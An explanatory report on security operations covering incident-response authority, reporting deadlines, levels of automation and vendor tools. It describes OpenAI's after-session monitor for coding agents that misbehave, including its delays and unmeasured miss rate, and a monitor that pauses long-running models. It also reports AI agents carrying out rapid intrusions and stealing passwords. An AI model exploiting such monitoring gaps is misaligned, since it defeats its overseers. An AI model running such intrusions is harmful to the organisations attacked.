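In March 2026, OpenAI described how it handles alerts about the coding agents its staff use. The account, summarised in IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), is unusual in giving figures for both volume and delay.

When an agent's session ends, a monitor built on the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with OpenAI's security rules. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it assigns any suspicious case a category and severity level and alerts the staff who investigate. People see only the conversations that appear problematic, which OpenAI considers a privacy protection for employees.

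Over five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000, fewer than one in 10,000, led to alerts of moderate severity, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from OpenAI employees who were deliberately testing the agents. Members of two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation, reviewed the moderate cases, which averaged about seven a day including the tests. People could read that many with some care, but few SOCs have such a short queue.

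The monitor's severity ratings largely determine how cases are sorted, so reviewers depend on those ratings being correct. Reviewers also hear about cases from employees, who can report an agent's behaviour through internal channels. OpenAI says the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported. This is reassuring about the cases people noticed, but OpenAI says it can't yet measure with confidence how many the monitor misses in real use.

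The 30 minutes begin when the session ends, so if an agent does something harmful in the first minute of a three-hour session, the alert may come nearly three and a half hours later. Someone then has to open it, and IT Brief UK doesn't say how long that takes. Reviewers can investigate and repair the damage, but because of the delay they usually can't stop the action. OpenAI says a faster monitor could eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

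### Why the person who knows the threat often can't act

The decision on Saturday night requires both the analyst's knowledge of the thief and the finance manager's knowledge of the payments. The company has given it to the finance manager because a mistake would harm his department. This is reasonable, because a security team that is unaffected by an outage will be tempted to disable too many accounts. But a manager who is responsible for punctual payments and has never dealt with a break-in will tend to keep the account running when it should be disabled.

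It is better to settle who may order a response before an incident than during one. Nelson and colleagues recommend giving everyone with a part in the response the authority they need for it, and documenting the roles in policy. They add that choosing a containment step is easier and faster when the criteria are already set, including how long the step should last. An emergency workaround might have to be removed within hours, while another measure could stay for two weeks or permanently.

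An authority granted in advance might read like this:

> At night and at weekends, the analyst on shift may disable an employee's account for up to 12 hours if there is strong evidence that someone else is using it. Accounts on the attached list need their owner's approval. The analyst must phone the owner within 15 minutes. The owner may order the account re-enabled after hearing the evidence, and the analyst records who gave the order and why.

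Under this rule, the analyst could have disabled the account at 02:35 and then called the finance manager. The manager would still have had more than five hours to find someone else to release the payments. He would also still have made the final decision, which makes the rule easier for him to accept.

Most of the negotiation will be about the list. Every department can name an account that must never go down, and if all of these are exempted, the rule will mainly cover the least important accounts. A time limit helps, because a manager who would refuse an open-ended shutdown may accept one that ends by noon. The list also goes out of date. If the finance employee took over the payment run last month, her account may not be on it yet.

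#### Outside monitoring providers

Many companies pay another firm to watch their systems, at least at night. Nelson and colleagues point out that such a provider can spot an attack earlier than the customer would because it can connect events across all its customers. If the same outside address turned up in three other companies' forwarding rules that week, the provider might be sure of the verdict within a minute, but it would be less likely than the customer to know about the payments at eight.

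The contract determines what the provider may do about a detected threat. Nelson and colleagues want it to state how information flows between the two firms, what authority the provider has to act for the customer, and what limits apply, for example on deactivating a service to contain an incident. They also suggest that organisations consider letting internet and cloud providers contain some attacks automatically, such as a large flood of traffic meant to knock a service offline. The customer would rarely have much to add to that decision, and the provider controls the equipment that can stop the flood.

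Some contracts only allow the provider to notify the customer. The customer then needs someone who will answer the phone at 02:35 and has the authority to act, and a company that hired a provider because it has no night shift may not have such a person. Providers often have privileged access to their customers' systems, and the more they are allowed to do, the more harm an attacker who breaks into the provider, or a dishonest employee there, could do. A company can reduce this risk by allowing the provider only a few actions and requiring it to report each one to someone on the company's staff.

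### Reporting deadlines that bring in executives

Companies choose their own rotas, but the law sets some deadlines. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to report serious incidents to investors in a public notice, Form 8-K. PwC reproduces the SEC staff's explanation of the deadline. The European Union's NIS2 directive (European Union, 2022) requires important organisations to submit a series of reports, and its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has separate rules for financial firms. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the deadlines for CIRCIA, the United States' planned rule on critical infrastructure.

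| Law | What starts the clock | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, Form 8-K | The company determines that an incident is material | Four business days | An amendment within four business days of determining missing details |
| NIS2 | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours | A fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware; a final report within a month of that notification |
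| DORA | The firm classifies an incident as major | Four hours, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident | An intermediate report within 72 hours of the first; a final report within a month of the intermediate one |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | The organisation reasonably believes that a qualifying incident occurred | 72 hours | A ransom payment has its own deadline, 24 hours after payment |

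#### The SEC rule

An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. If executives decide on a Wednesday that an incident is material, the notice is due the following Tuesday. A company can ask for a delay, but the notice is still due on time unless the US Attorney General concludes that publishing it would put national security or the public at substantial risk, and tells the SEC so in writing before the deadline.

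Executives can't delay the decision to gain time. Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) quotes the instruction that the company must decide "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident". An unfinished investigation doesn't justify a late notice either, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure*. The company has to publish what it knows, state what is missing and amend the notice later. So the executives' version of a report has to be usable before the investigation is complete, and a clear list of unknowns becomes part of a legal filing.

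Many companies disclose an incident without calling it material. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed a new incident since April 2024, 26 of which used Item 8.01, the part of the form meant for voluntary announcements. Gerding (2024), then the SEC official in charge of company disclosures, said that a company that discloses early this way must still decide whether the incident was material.

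The rule also affects small incidents, because the SEC (2023) counts a series of related intrusions as one incident even if each would be immaterial alone. It had also proposed requiring companies to disclose unrelated small incidents that together had become material. Companies objected that they had too many events to report them all to senior management, and the SEC dropped the proposal, partly because tracking every immaterial event might have required extensive controls. AI agents could reduce the work of such tracking. Tracking already matters for related intrusions, because if three analysts each close an alert about the same thief, no executive will consider the three alerts together.

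In January 2026 the SEC's chair began a wider review of company disclosure. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) asked for comments by 13 April on how to focus the rules on material information. Regulation S-K requires companies to disclose each year how they manage cybersecurity risk, while the four-day deadline is in Form 8-K.

#### The European rules

NIS2 reports go to a national authority or incident response team, so they need not alarm investors, but the duty to report starts sooner. According to a summary by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or damage to other people or organisations. A company may therefore have to report an incident before it has caused any harm.

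The first report, an early warning, is short and mainly indicates whether the incident was probably deliberate and whether it could affect other countries. Luxembourg's regulator, ILR, accepts an early warning even when the organisation can't yet tell what the impact is or whether the incident is significant. The 72-hour notification must include more detail, including an initial assessment of severity and impact. By then the lawyers need most of what the analyst knows, in language a regulator can follow.

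DORA's first deadline is the tightest. A bank that classifies an incident as major at 03:00 on a Saturday has until 07:00 to notify its regulator, so someone with authority to file has to be on the rota at weekends. Delaying the classification gains little, because the 24-hour limit starts when the bank becomes aware of the incident.

Manufacturers have similar duties. According to a table by the law firm Taylor Wessing, since 11 September 2026 they have had 24 hours to report a severe incident affecting the security of their products with digital elements, and must file fuller reports after 72 hours and a month.

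#### CIRCIA

CIRCIA would apply to organisations that run critical infrastructure in the United States. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. In June 2026 it held public meetings to gather more views (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). Many commenters had asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and everyone else may report voluntarily.

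### Can an AI report start the clock?

Suppose an agent finishes its investigation at 02:20 on Saturday and correctly concludes that thieves have copied the records of 200,000 customers, but nobody reads the report until 09:00 on Monday. If the company became aware of the incident when the agent finished, its NIS2 early warning is by then more than 30 hours late.

The clock on the SEC's four-business-day disclosure deadline would not have started, because it starts when the company determines that an incident is material to its investors. An agent's report about stolen records is only evidence for that determination. The company would find it harder to argue that it had no duty yet to decide materiality without unreasonable delay, because that duty begins when the incident is discovered. A company that installed an agent to discover incidents would have trouble arguing that the agent's report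 was not a discovery, although it could argue that a weekend's delay was reasonable.

Under NIS2, reporting deadlines depend on when an organisation becomes "aware" of an incident. If awareness required a person to have read and believed the report, a company could postpone its deadlines by leaving reports unopened, which can't be what the EU intended. ILR's guidance counts the 24 hours from detection, and software can detect an incident. CIRCIA's phrase "reasonably believing" suggests that a person must hold the belief, but a regulator could still ask why nobody at the company had read the report sooner.

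The opposite reading, that every malicious verdict starts the reporting deadline running, would be unworkable. Real attacks are rare in most queues, so most of a company's notifications to regulators would be false alarms, such as employees logging in while on holiday. The laws avoid much of this problem by requiring the incident to be significant, major or material, and most verdicts about single alerts fall far short of that threshold. Reports like the one about the customer records are harder to judge because the agent has described both an attack and its serious consequences.

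DORA's four-hour limit runs from the time an incident is classified. If a bank lets an agent assign the official class, the agent may start the four hours by filling in a field. The bank can avoid this by having the agent propose a class and a person confirm it, as long as that person is on call, since the 24-hour limit may already be running.

None of the rules in force settles whether a machine's conclusion counts as the organisation's own. Until a regulator or court decides, a cautious company would count the deadline from when a credible report of a serious incident arrives, even if nobody has opened it. The company should record when the report arrived, when someone first read it and when an executive decided what to do. Starting the count early carries little risk under NIS2, because the early warning is short and the company can correct it later. A public notice to investors is much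 harder to retract, so a person should check the evidence before making the SEC decision, without waiting for the weekend to end.

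## Which responses run automatically, and which wait for a person?

On the Saturday night in the example, software could end the thief's session at 02:11, switch off the forwarding rule, disable the employee's account, or turn off automatic forwarding for the whole company. The company might let the software end sessions automatically but require a person to approve any change that affects everybody's mail. The company has to make these choices before the alert arrives, because at 02:11 only the night analyst is available to make them.

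### What organisations weigh

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) advises security leaders to consider how much harm a mistake would do and whether someone could undo it. A company also needs to consider how much harm will happen before someone notices the mistake and reverses it. An administrator can re-enable an account in a minute, but if supplier payments were due at eight and the account is restored at ten, the company has still missed the deadline. Ending a session can't be undone, but it does little harm because the employee only has to sign in again.

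The blast radius of an action is how many people and systems it affects if it is wrong. One mistaken lockout affects a single employee and whoever depends on her. But software applies the same rule to every alert, so it can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone responds. If the company changed its internet provider over a weekend, every employee might seem to be signing in from an unfamiliar network on Monday morning, and a rule that treats this as a sign of theft could lock out the entire office. It helps to cap automatic lockouts at, for example, five accounts an hour and require a person's approval for any more.

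Confidence in the verdict matters more when software acts than when it advises. The useful figure is precision, the share of flagged cases that are real attacks. If the triage system in the earlier base-rate example locked a different account for every alert it flagged, it would lock out about a thousand legitimate users to stop ten attackers.

A system's importance can be a reason either to act automatically or to wait for a person. The finance employee releases payments, so disabling her account could delay them, but leaving it open could let an attacker send them. Companies often exempt their most important systems from automatic action, which protects those systems from false positives but gives an attacker more time where he can do the most damage.

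The faster an attack moves, the less time anyone has to decide how to respond. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) describes an intrusion, handled by the incident responder Matt Bromiley, in which the attacker went from exploring the network to moving between machines within minutes. Exploration is normally slow manual work, which gives defenders time to catch up. Bromiley suspected that AI had written the attacker's scripts but had no proof. A fraudster who is reading invoices does harm more gradually, so a half-hour wait for the finance manager may be acceptable. To set an exact limit, a company would have to estimate how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

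### From closing alerts to changing code

The table lists common responses, roughly from least to most disruptive. The last column gives a plausible arrangement for an ordinary company. It isn't an industry standard.

| Action | If the verdict is wrong | Undoing it | Plausible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | The attacker stays, and probably nobody notices | Easy, if anyone looks again | Automatic for familiar harmless patterns, with people checking a sample |
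| Move an email to quarantine | Someone misses a message for a while | An administrator restores it | Automatic |
| End a session | The employee signs in again | Unnecessary | Automatic |
| Disable an account | One person can't work, and others may depend on her | Minutes, once someone notices | Automatic on strong evidence, with approval for a short list of accounts |
| Isolate a laptop | One person loses the network, perhaps in the middle of a task | Minutes, if security staff can still reach the machine | Automatic on strong evidence, except for machines with special uses |
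| Stop a production server | Customers lose a service | Minutes to hours, and lost orders may not come back | A person approves |
| Change code or a company-wide setting | Every user may run into the problem, possibly weeks later | Staff can restore the old version but not always undo its effects | A person approves after testing |

Closing an alert disrupts nobody, so it is easy to automate too freely. Users complain within hours when their accounts are wrongly disabled, but a team may not learn that an alert was wrongly closed until a supplier asks about a missing payment. A company that closes some alerts automatically, as Elastic does, should therefore have people reopen a random sample to check for mistakes.

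A company can sometimes redesign an action to make it safe to automate. Zeltser's example is an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. If the agent deletes messages permanently, one error can destroy a legitimate message. In a summary published by SANS, he suggests moving the messages to a quarantine where an administrator can restore them, and then letting the agent handle routine removals by itself.

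Palo Alto Networks' playbook leaves disabling an account to an analyst, while Microsoft's software does it automatically. This may be because the playbook uses only signs related to one forwarding rule, while Microsoft's software combines signals from several products.

Isolating a laptop is usually about as serious as disabling an account, but it depends on what the laptop is used for. On a hospital ward, nurses may be using it to look up doses. A detection tool can identify the laptop's model and its owner's name, but it has no record of that use unless somebody entered it.

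### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Many companies would struggle to say which of these actions their AI can already take. Zeltser says that without a record, a security team has to piece together the answer from tool settings, written procedures and the memory of whoever set up the tools. In August 2026 he published the Security Autonomy Matrix, a table for keeping that record. It has one row for each workflow in which an AI's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse, including workflows where a person still approves every action.

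Zeltser distinguishes authority, meaning what the agent may do, from autonomy, meaning how independently it may do it. An agent can have the authority to disable accounts and very little autonomy, if a person must approve each one. He adapted his five levels of autonomy from the scale that the engineering body SAE uses for self-driving cars:

| Level | Who does what | The thief's session on Saturday |
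|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person does all the work | The analyst reads the logs and ends the session |
| Advisory | The AI recommends, and a person carries out the action | The agent recommends ending the session, and the analyst does it |
| Supervised | The AI carries out the action after a person approves it | The agent prepares the command and waits for the analyst's approval |
| Conditional | The AI acts within set limits, and a person handles exceptions | The agent ends the session, but asks if the account is on a protected list |
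| Independent | The AI acts, and a person audits its actions afterwards | The agent ends the session, and the team reviews it on Monday |

The Supervised level is the same as having a human in the loop, and the Conditional level is close to having a human on the loop. Zeltser considers the move from Supervised to Conditional the biggest jump in authority, because Conditional is the first level at which the AI can act without approval for each action.

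The same words have different meanings on other scales. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Levels of Autonomy*, "supervised" means that a person approves a plan and the AI then carries it out as a batch. A company that says its agents are supervised may therefore be approving each lockout individually or approving a single plan that includes fifty.

#### A row for the Saturday case

Each row of the matrix records five decisions. The first is the level of autonomy, which Zeltser sets separately for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. An agent may, for example, read mailboxes by itself but need approval to delete anything. These categories fit an email agent well but are rather broad for responding to attacks, because switching off one forwarding rule and disabling the finance director's account would both count as writing. The illustrative row below therefore names specific actions.

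| Decision | Entry for "Thief in an employee's account" |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Independent for reading sign-in records and mail rules; Conditional for ending sessions, switching off forwarding rules and disabling ordinary accounts for up to 12 hours; Supervised for disabling accounts on the finance list; Manual for company-wide mail settings |
| Accountable person | The head of security operations |
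| Gate (where a person approves, overrides or reverses the action) | The finance manager or deputy approves any lockout of a listed account; if neither answers within 30 minutes, the software disables it. The analyst on shift can reverse any other lockout |
| Residual risk (the harm that remains possible, and the safeguard against it) | The software may lock out an employee who is travelling; the 12-hour limit and a staffed security phone line keep the harm small |
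| Reevaluation trigger | Two wrongful lockouts in a quarter, a new version of the agent's model, or a change in who releases payments; the row expires on 28 February 2027 |

Writing the row down can help the company notice that accounts on the finance list are only nominally Supervised, because the software acts anyway after 30 minutes without an answer. At three in the morning, when nobody is likely to answer, the agent is in effect working at the Conditional level with a delay. A company that copied the same timeout into the row for its payment server would automate that server's shutdown without having decided to.

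Every grant of autonomy has an end date. An agent might start at Supervised and move up if its record supports the change. The row also lists what would move it back down, which in Zeltser's example for the phishing agent is removing two legitimate messages in a quarter. Such a trigger needs to account for how many messages the agent removes, because two mistakes would be alarming in 20 removals but excellent in 20,000.

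The team also reviews the decision again after a significant change of model, because it granted the agent autonomy based on how the previous model performed. This rule may be the hardest to follow, since AI companies now release new models every few months or faster, and a team might have to review the same row several times a year. Replaying old cases with known answers would make each review quicker.

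Zeltser would have leaders weigh the blast radius of a mistake against how fast someone can reverse it, and let the AI act alone only when the reversal is fast enough. He gives no formula for this, so two sensible leaders could choose different levels for the same row. The table itself doesn't stop an agent from doing anything, so Zeltser wants each row enforced through the tools' permission settings, or through a manual check where the settings fall short. A team that relies on the settings has to know exactly what they do, which is not always obvious.

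### Products that act without approval

#### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

In the wire-fraud case described earlier, Microsoft's automatic attack disruption finally disabled the employee's account. The software first combines signals from laptops, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, then identifies the accounts and machines the attacker is using, and then contains them. It leaves the investigation and the return to service to the customer's staff.

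The software can contain a device, which blocks communication to and from it, or isolate it. Isolation cuts off most of the device's network traffic for a limited time but keeps it connected to the security services that staff need to examine it. For accounts, the software can disable the user or "contain" them. Containing a user blocks the account's use on machines that run Microsoft's protection but leaves the account enabled in the company's directory. That would probably not stop the Saturday thief, who may be reading the mail in a browser on his own computer. To stop him, the software would have to disable the account, which would put the payments at risk again.

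Microsoft says it maintains a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment actions, based on real production data. It defines confidence as the precision of the detectors, so the figure takes the base rate into account. If the figure holds, at most about 10 in every 1,000 containments are mistaken, a far lower share than in the base-rate example's triage system. Microsoft achieves this partly by acting only when many signals agree, and it doesn't say how many attacks fall short of the threshold and continue. An average over all customers may also hide higher error rates at companies with unusual habits, such as a firm whose engineers sign in from a different country every week.

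Microsoft first runs new detectors in an audit mode, then gradually releases those that meet its requirements. A company could do the same with its own agent by recording for a month which accounts the agent would have disabled, then asking the account owners what they had been doing.

Customers can exclude particular accounts, devices and internet addresses from automatic containment. According to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, the company advises against this, and customers must open a support case to opt out completely. They would then still receive alerts, but the software would take no automatic action.

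One option for device groups, "Semi - require approval for all folders", could easily mislead a manager. Its description says that all remediation actions require approval, but Microsoft's setup instructions say that the "Semi" level allows attack disruption to start without manual approval. A manager who chose this option could reasonably believe that a person approves everything, and enter "Supervised" in the matrix, while the software could still cut those machines off. Only the "No automated response" setting excludes the group from attack disruption. It also turns off automated investigation for those devices, so a manager can't use it to remove only the containment.

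A customer's own automation can also undo an automated response. Some companies run a program that regularly checks that every current employee has an enabled account. Microsoft warns that such a program could re-enable an account that attack disruption has just disabled, which would let the attacker back in.

#### Amazon's quarantine of leaked keys

Programs that use Amazon's cloud, AWS, often identify themselves with an access key, which works much like a password. Developers sometimes accidentally publish these keys with their code. According to Trend Micro's *Check for IAM users with compromised credentials*, AWS finds exposed keys through methods such as scanning public code repositories, then attaches a restrictive policy to the key's user account.

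This verdict is unusually easy to reach because anyone could have copied a working key from a public website, so AWS doesn't need to check the owner's circumstances. AWS also chose a fairly narrow response. Its policy, last edited in March 2026, stops the account from starting new servers, creating more users or keys, changing permissions, and running AI models at the owner's expense. The stated aim is to limit fraud and unauthorised charges "while not impacting the existing resources", so servers that are already running stay up.

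The policy can still interrupt a business. It blocks reading files from Amazon's storage service, so a program that used the leaked key to fetch customers' documents would stop working. It also doesn't prevent an intruder from shutting down servers on EC2, Amazon's main server-rental service, if the key already carried that permission. Blocking the key completely would be safer against the thief but would stop every program that relied on it. AWS instead applies the partial block, opens a support case with instructions, and warns the customer not to remove the policy in the meantime.

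#### Darktrace's two modes

Darktrace sells AI software that detects and stops attacks by learning what each device on a network normally does. When a device behaves oddly, the software can respond with increasing severity. It can block one type of connection, restrict the device to its usual behaviour, block all its incoming or outgoing traffic, or quarantine it entirely. Restricting a device to its usual behaviour is a good compromise because the employee using it can probably keep working, although the software will also block her if she has a legitimate reason to do something new.

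Darktrace's customers can run the product autonomously or in Human Confirmation mode, in which it recommends an action and waits for a person to approve it. They can also limit autonomous action to certain hours, devices or events, for example by requiring approval during the day but not at night. Darktrace says many customers start with confirmation and switch to full autonomy within weeks, but it doesn't say how many or what evidence persuades them.

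A response that requires confirmation protects a company only if somebody approves it. *Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019) describes a ransomware attack on a Darktrace customer that was using confirmation mode. It began when one device downloaded a program from a server that no other device on the network had ever contacted. The software recommended blocking that connection, but nobody approved the block. When the device contacted the server again, the software recommended blocking all its outgoing traffic. The device then made more than 160,000 failed attempts to connect to other machines, went quiet for several days, and then placed files on 38 of them. By the end, at least 40 machines were encrypting the company's files.

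Heinemeyer works for Darktrace and wrote the account to sell its autonomous mode. He doesn't say why nobody responded, or how many other recommendations were waiting for approval. If hundreds of them were about harmless activity, autonomous mode would have acted on those as well.

The case does show that waiting can make the necessary response more disruptive. At the start, the company could have blocked a single connection, which would have inconvenienced almost nobody if the verdict was wrong. A few days later, it would have had to quarantine 40 machines. An organisation that requires approval even for mild actions may end up asking a person to approve a severe one.

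#### Where language models fit in

In all three products, a specialised detector triggers a response from a short list. Microsoft uses several kinds of machine learning, including small language models, but the software can't create new responses. An LLM agent with many tools can respond in many more ways, and the makers of such agents seem more cautious about letting them act.

Microsoft's Perception system, which became generally available in November 2026, coordinates teams of agents that simulate attacks, investigate alerts and fix weaknesses. According to Darktrace, a Microsoft partner, the customer's security team sets the limits and approves high-impact actions. In the same month, Darktrace released a connector that lets a customer's own AI assistant query Darktrace products and take some actions in them. Darktrace advises customers to have people oversee actions that could cause disruption,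 and offers a read-only mode that hides the tools for changing data. In its example of a triage session, the assistant suggests what to do with each alert and the analyst decides.

### A monitor that pauses the work

Automatic containment followed by a human decision can also be useful when the suspected threat is an AI model. Some of OpenAI's models work by themselves for very long periods. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause such a model's session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the model continue if the monitor was wrong.

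This reverses the usual approval step. The software can stop the session without permission, but a person has to decide to restart it. This is sensible when a pause does little harm. Most long-running work can wait an hour, though a payment run due at eight may not be able to.

OpenAI lets the user decide, since he knows what he asked the model to do and can often tell whether a strange step was part of the task. But he also wants the task finished, which may tempt him to press "continue" too quickly. The finance manager in the Saturday case is in the same position with his payments.

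### Why repairs usually wait for a person

Containment gives defenders time, and the best containment steps are temporary and the same in every case. Software can disable the finance employee's account with a routine command, and an administrator can re-enable it with another. A repair is meant to last and often requires a change nobody has made before. If the thief got in through a flaw in the company's own login page, somebody has to write new code for that page.

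An AI model can write the fix, and may write it well, but the new code has to close the hole and still do everything the old code did. Suppose the model fixes the login page by rejecting any sign-in that arrives through an intermediate server. This blocks the thief's phishing page, but also the 200 employees in a branch office whose traffic passes through such a server. A test might catch this if someone had thought to write one for the branch office. Otherwise, the engineer who set up the office's network is most likely to notice.

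Repairs are usually less urgent as well, because once the company has contained the attack, an hour's delay in fixing the page does much less harm than it would have while the attacker was still inside. Software teams already review changes before they reach customers. An engineer proposes a change, automated tests run, and a colleague approves it. An AI-written patch can go through the same steps, so the company doesn't have to invent a new form of oversight. Figma's agents work this way by default, leaving their fixes as drafts for an engineer.

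The exception is a flaw that attackers are already exploiting and that the company can contain only by shutting down the service. Approving the patch within minutes may then be better than reviewing it properly. The company can still release the patch to a small share of users first and watch for errors. It can also look for a temporary measure, such as switching off only the feature that contains the flaw, to contain the threat and make the patch less urgent.

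The same reasoning applies to settings. An agent could turn off automatic forwarding for everyone with one command at 02:11, but that would break every legitimate forwarding rule in the company, including those of people who forward mail to a colleague during parental leave. The security team can block the thief's address immediately and discuss whether to turn off forwarding for everyone with the owner of the mail system on Monday.

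### Industrial systems

Cutting a suspicious computer off from the network is normally safe in an office, but it may not be in a factory or a power station. If the computer controls a cooling pump, isolating it could stop the pump and damage equipment or injure someone. If it only displays the temperature, isolating it prevents operators from seeing that reading. The right response depends on the state of the physical process at that moment, and a security tool that watches network traffic may have no information about it.

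A control engineer therefore needs to take part in the decision. The engineer may know of a better response than the attacker or the security team would expect, such as running the plant by hand for a few hours while the team examines the controller. NIST's guide also lets senior leadership reserve some decisions for itself, and stopping a production line that can hurt people is an obvious candidate.

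Automation can still help at the boundary between the office network and the plant, which many attackers cross after entering through the office network. If software blocks a suspicious connection there, the machines can usually keep running without it. The company should check this in advance, because some plants receive their production orders over the same connection.

Many security teams can't yet see these systems well enough to automate anything. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 16% of respondents said their SOC covered all their at-risk industrial and smart devices, and 29% said it covered some. The question also included building systems and smart sensors. Crowley describes the remaining 55% as having no full coverage, but the 29% with partial coverage also lack full coverage, so by these figures the total is 84%. The 55% either have no coverage or don't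 know.

### What organisations say they do

Darktrace's survey for *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) asked most directly about automatic action. *How to Evaluate AI Vendors* (Bali, 2026) reports that 14% of respondents said they let AI act without human approval, while 74% said they were limiting its autonomy in their SOC until its explanations improved. Darktrace ran the online survey with the research firm AimPoint Group in October and November 2025. The 1,540 respondents were security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries, most of them in leadership roles.

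Oddly, 89% also said they could clearly see the reasoning behind their AI tools' output. They may have found that a clear explanation isn't enough. An agent can clearly explain why it classified the finance employee's account as stolen and still be wrong because it didn't have her holiday request.

Darktrace sells autonomous response and advertises its ability to explain its decisions, so it benefits from a finding that buyers want what it sells. It also says 85% of its own customers deploy detection and autonomous response together. This is compatible with the 14% figure because Darktrace's customers chose a product that can act, and some of them run it in confirmation mode. The survey is also more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

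The SANS survey of SOCs, published in June 2026, had 444 respondents who work in monitoring or security operations. SANS (2026) separately questioned 69 senior security executives. Dataminr, which sells security products, was a sponsor (Dataminr, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, 2026). Crowley found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% without one. Those without one may never have formally considered which actions should wait for approval, since an analyst who pastes a log into a chatbot and then disables an account has approved the action herself. Crowley worries that such analysts will accept results they can't check.

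*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers a separate SANS survey on AI, with a sample that Help Net Security gives as 536 IT and security professionals. Bromiley, the responder who described the fast intrusion, works for the company Prophet Security, and the security company Backslash distributes the report. In the survey, 78% of practitioners used AI as part of their security strategy, and 7% of those users called their deployment fully autonomous, with very little oversight. That is between 5% and 6% of everyone who answered, well below Darktrace's 14%. The wording probably accounts for some of the gap. A company whose AI acts alone only to quarantine email could truthfully say that it lets AI act without approval, but would be unlikely to call the whole deployment autonomous.

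Bromiley's respondents also said which tasks they were confident an AI could decide without human involvement. Sorting threats into types came first, at 49%, followed by deciding which weaknesses to fix first, at 40%. Incident response was at 37%, and confirming that a threat is real was at only 30%. It is odd that more respondents were confident in AI for response than for confirmation, because responding to a threat that doesn't exist is a mistake however well the AI does it. Perhaps they were thinking of mild responses, for which a doubtful verdict is good enough.

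They have reason for doubt. In the same survey, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% a year earlier, and about two-thirds said that an AI tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year. Yet only 37% tracked precision, which Microsoft uses to decide whether a detector may act alone, and 25% tracked the share of real threats that their AI caught. A larger share, 45%, measured the time and money they saved, but savings alone don't show whether an AI tool is reliable enough to disable an account without approval.

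All of these surveys probably undercount automatic action. Attack disruption is built into Microsoft's security products and stays on unless a customer asks for it to be switched off. A manager who has never opened its settings might tell a survey that no AI at the company acts without approval, even though attack disruption can disable an account on its own. Zeltser suggests that a company start with a matrix of just two or three rows, listing the authority its AI already has.

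## When does acting at once beat waiting for approval?

In the Saturday case, the company's software could disable the finance employee's account at 02:11 or ask the finance manager and wait up to half an hour for an answer. The manager knows about the payments and might prevent a mistake, but waiting gives the thief more time. Whether to wait depends partly on how much an intruder can do in that half-hour.

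### How fast intruders move

The security company CrowdStrike introduced the best-known measure, breakout time, which it defines as the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system (CrowdStrike, 2026). Defenders can stop the attack by cutting off one machine if they act before the breakout, but afterwards they have to find the other machines the intruder has reached.

CrowdStrike reports that the average breakout time for criminal intrusions fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, when the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, it saw data theft begin within four minutes of the break-in. ReliaQuest (2026), a competitor, reports an average breakout time of 34 minutes and a minimum of four. Both companies sell automated defences and benefit from alarming numbers, though the closeness of their averages is somewhat reassuring. The averages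 exclude intruders who never leave the first machine, so they don't show how often an unanswered alert turns into a wider attack.

AI agents can work even faster. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an agent's attack inside an Argentine healthcare organisation, which CrowdStrike traced. When the network's defences blocked the agent's first attempt, it switched tactics within 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that controls logins. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, told Columbus that agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, while human attackers issue dozens. In July, an agent completed a full attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. CrowdStrike's chief executive has since said that "breakout time is over", and the company is debating what to measure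 instead.

Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which might install ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, reports that the median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the pattern appeared in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. In those cases, analysts no longer have several hours to act on a routine malware alert before the more dangerous group arrives. Kutscher advises security teams to give such alerts high priority.

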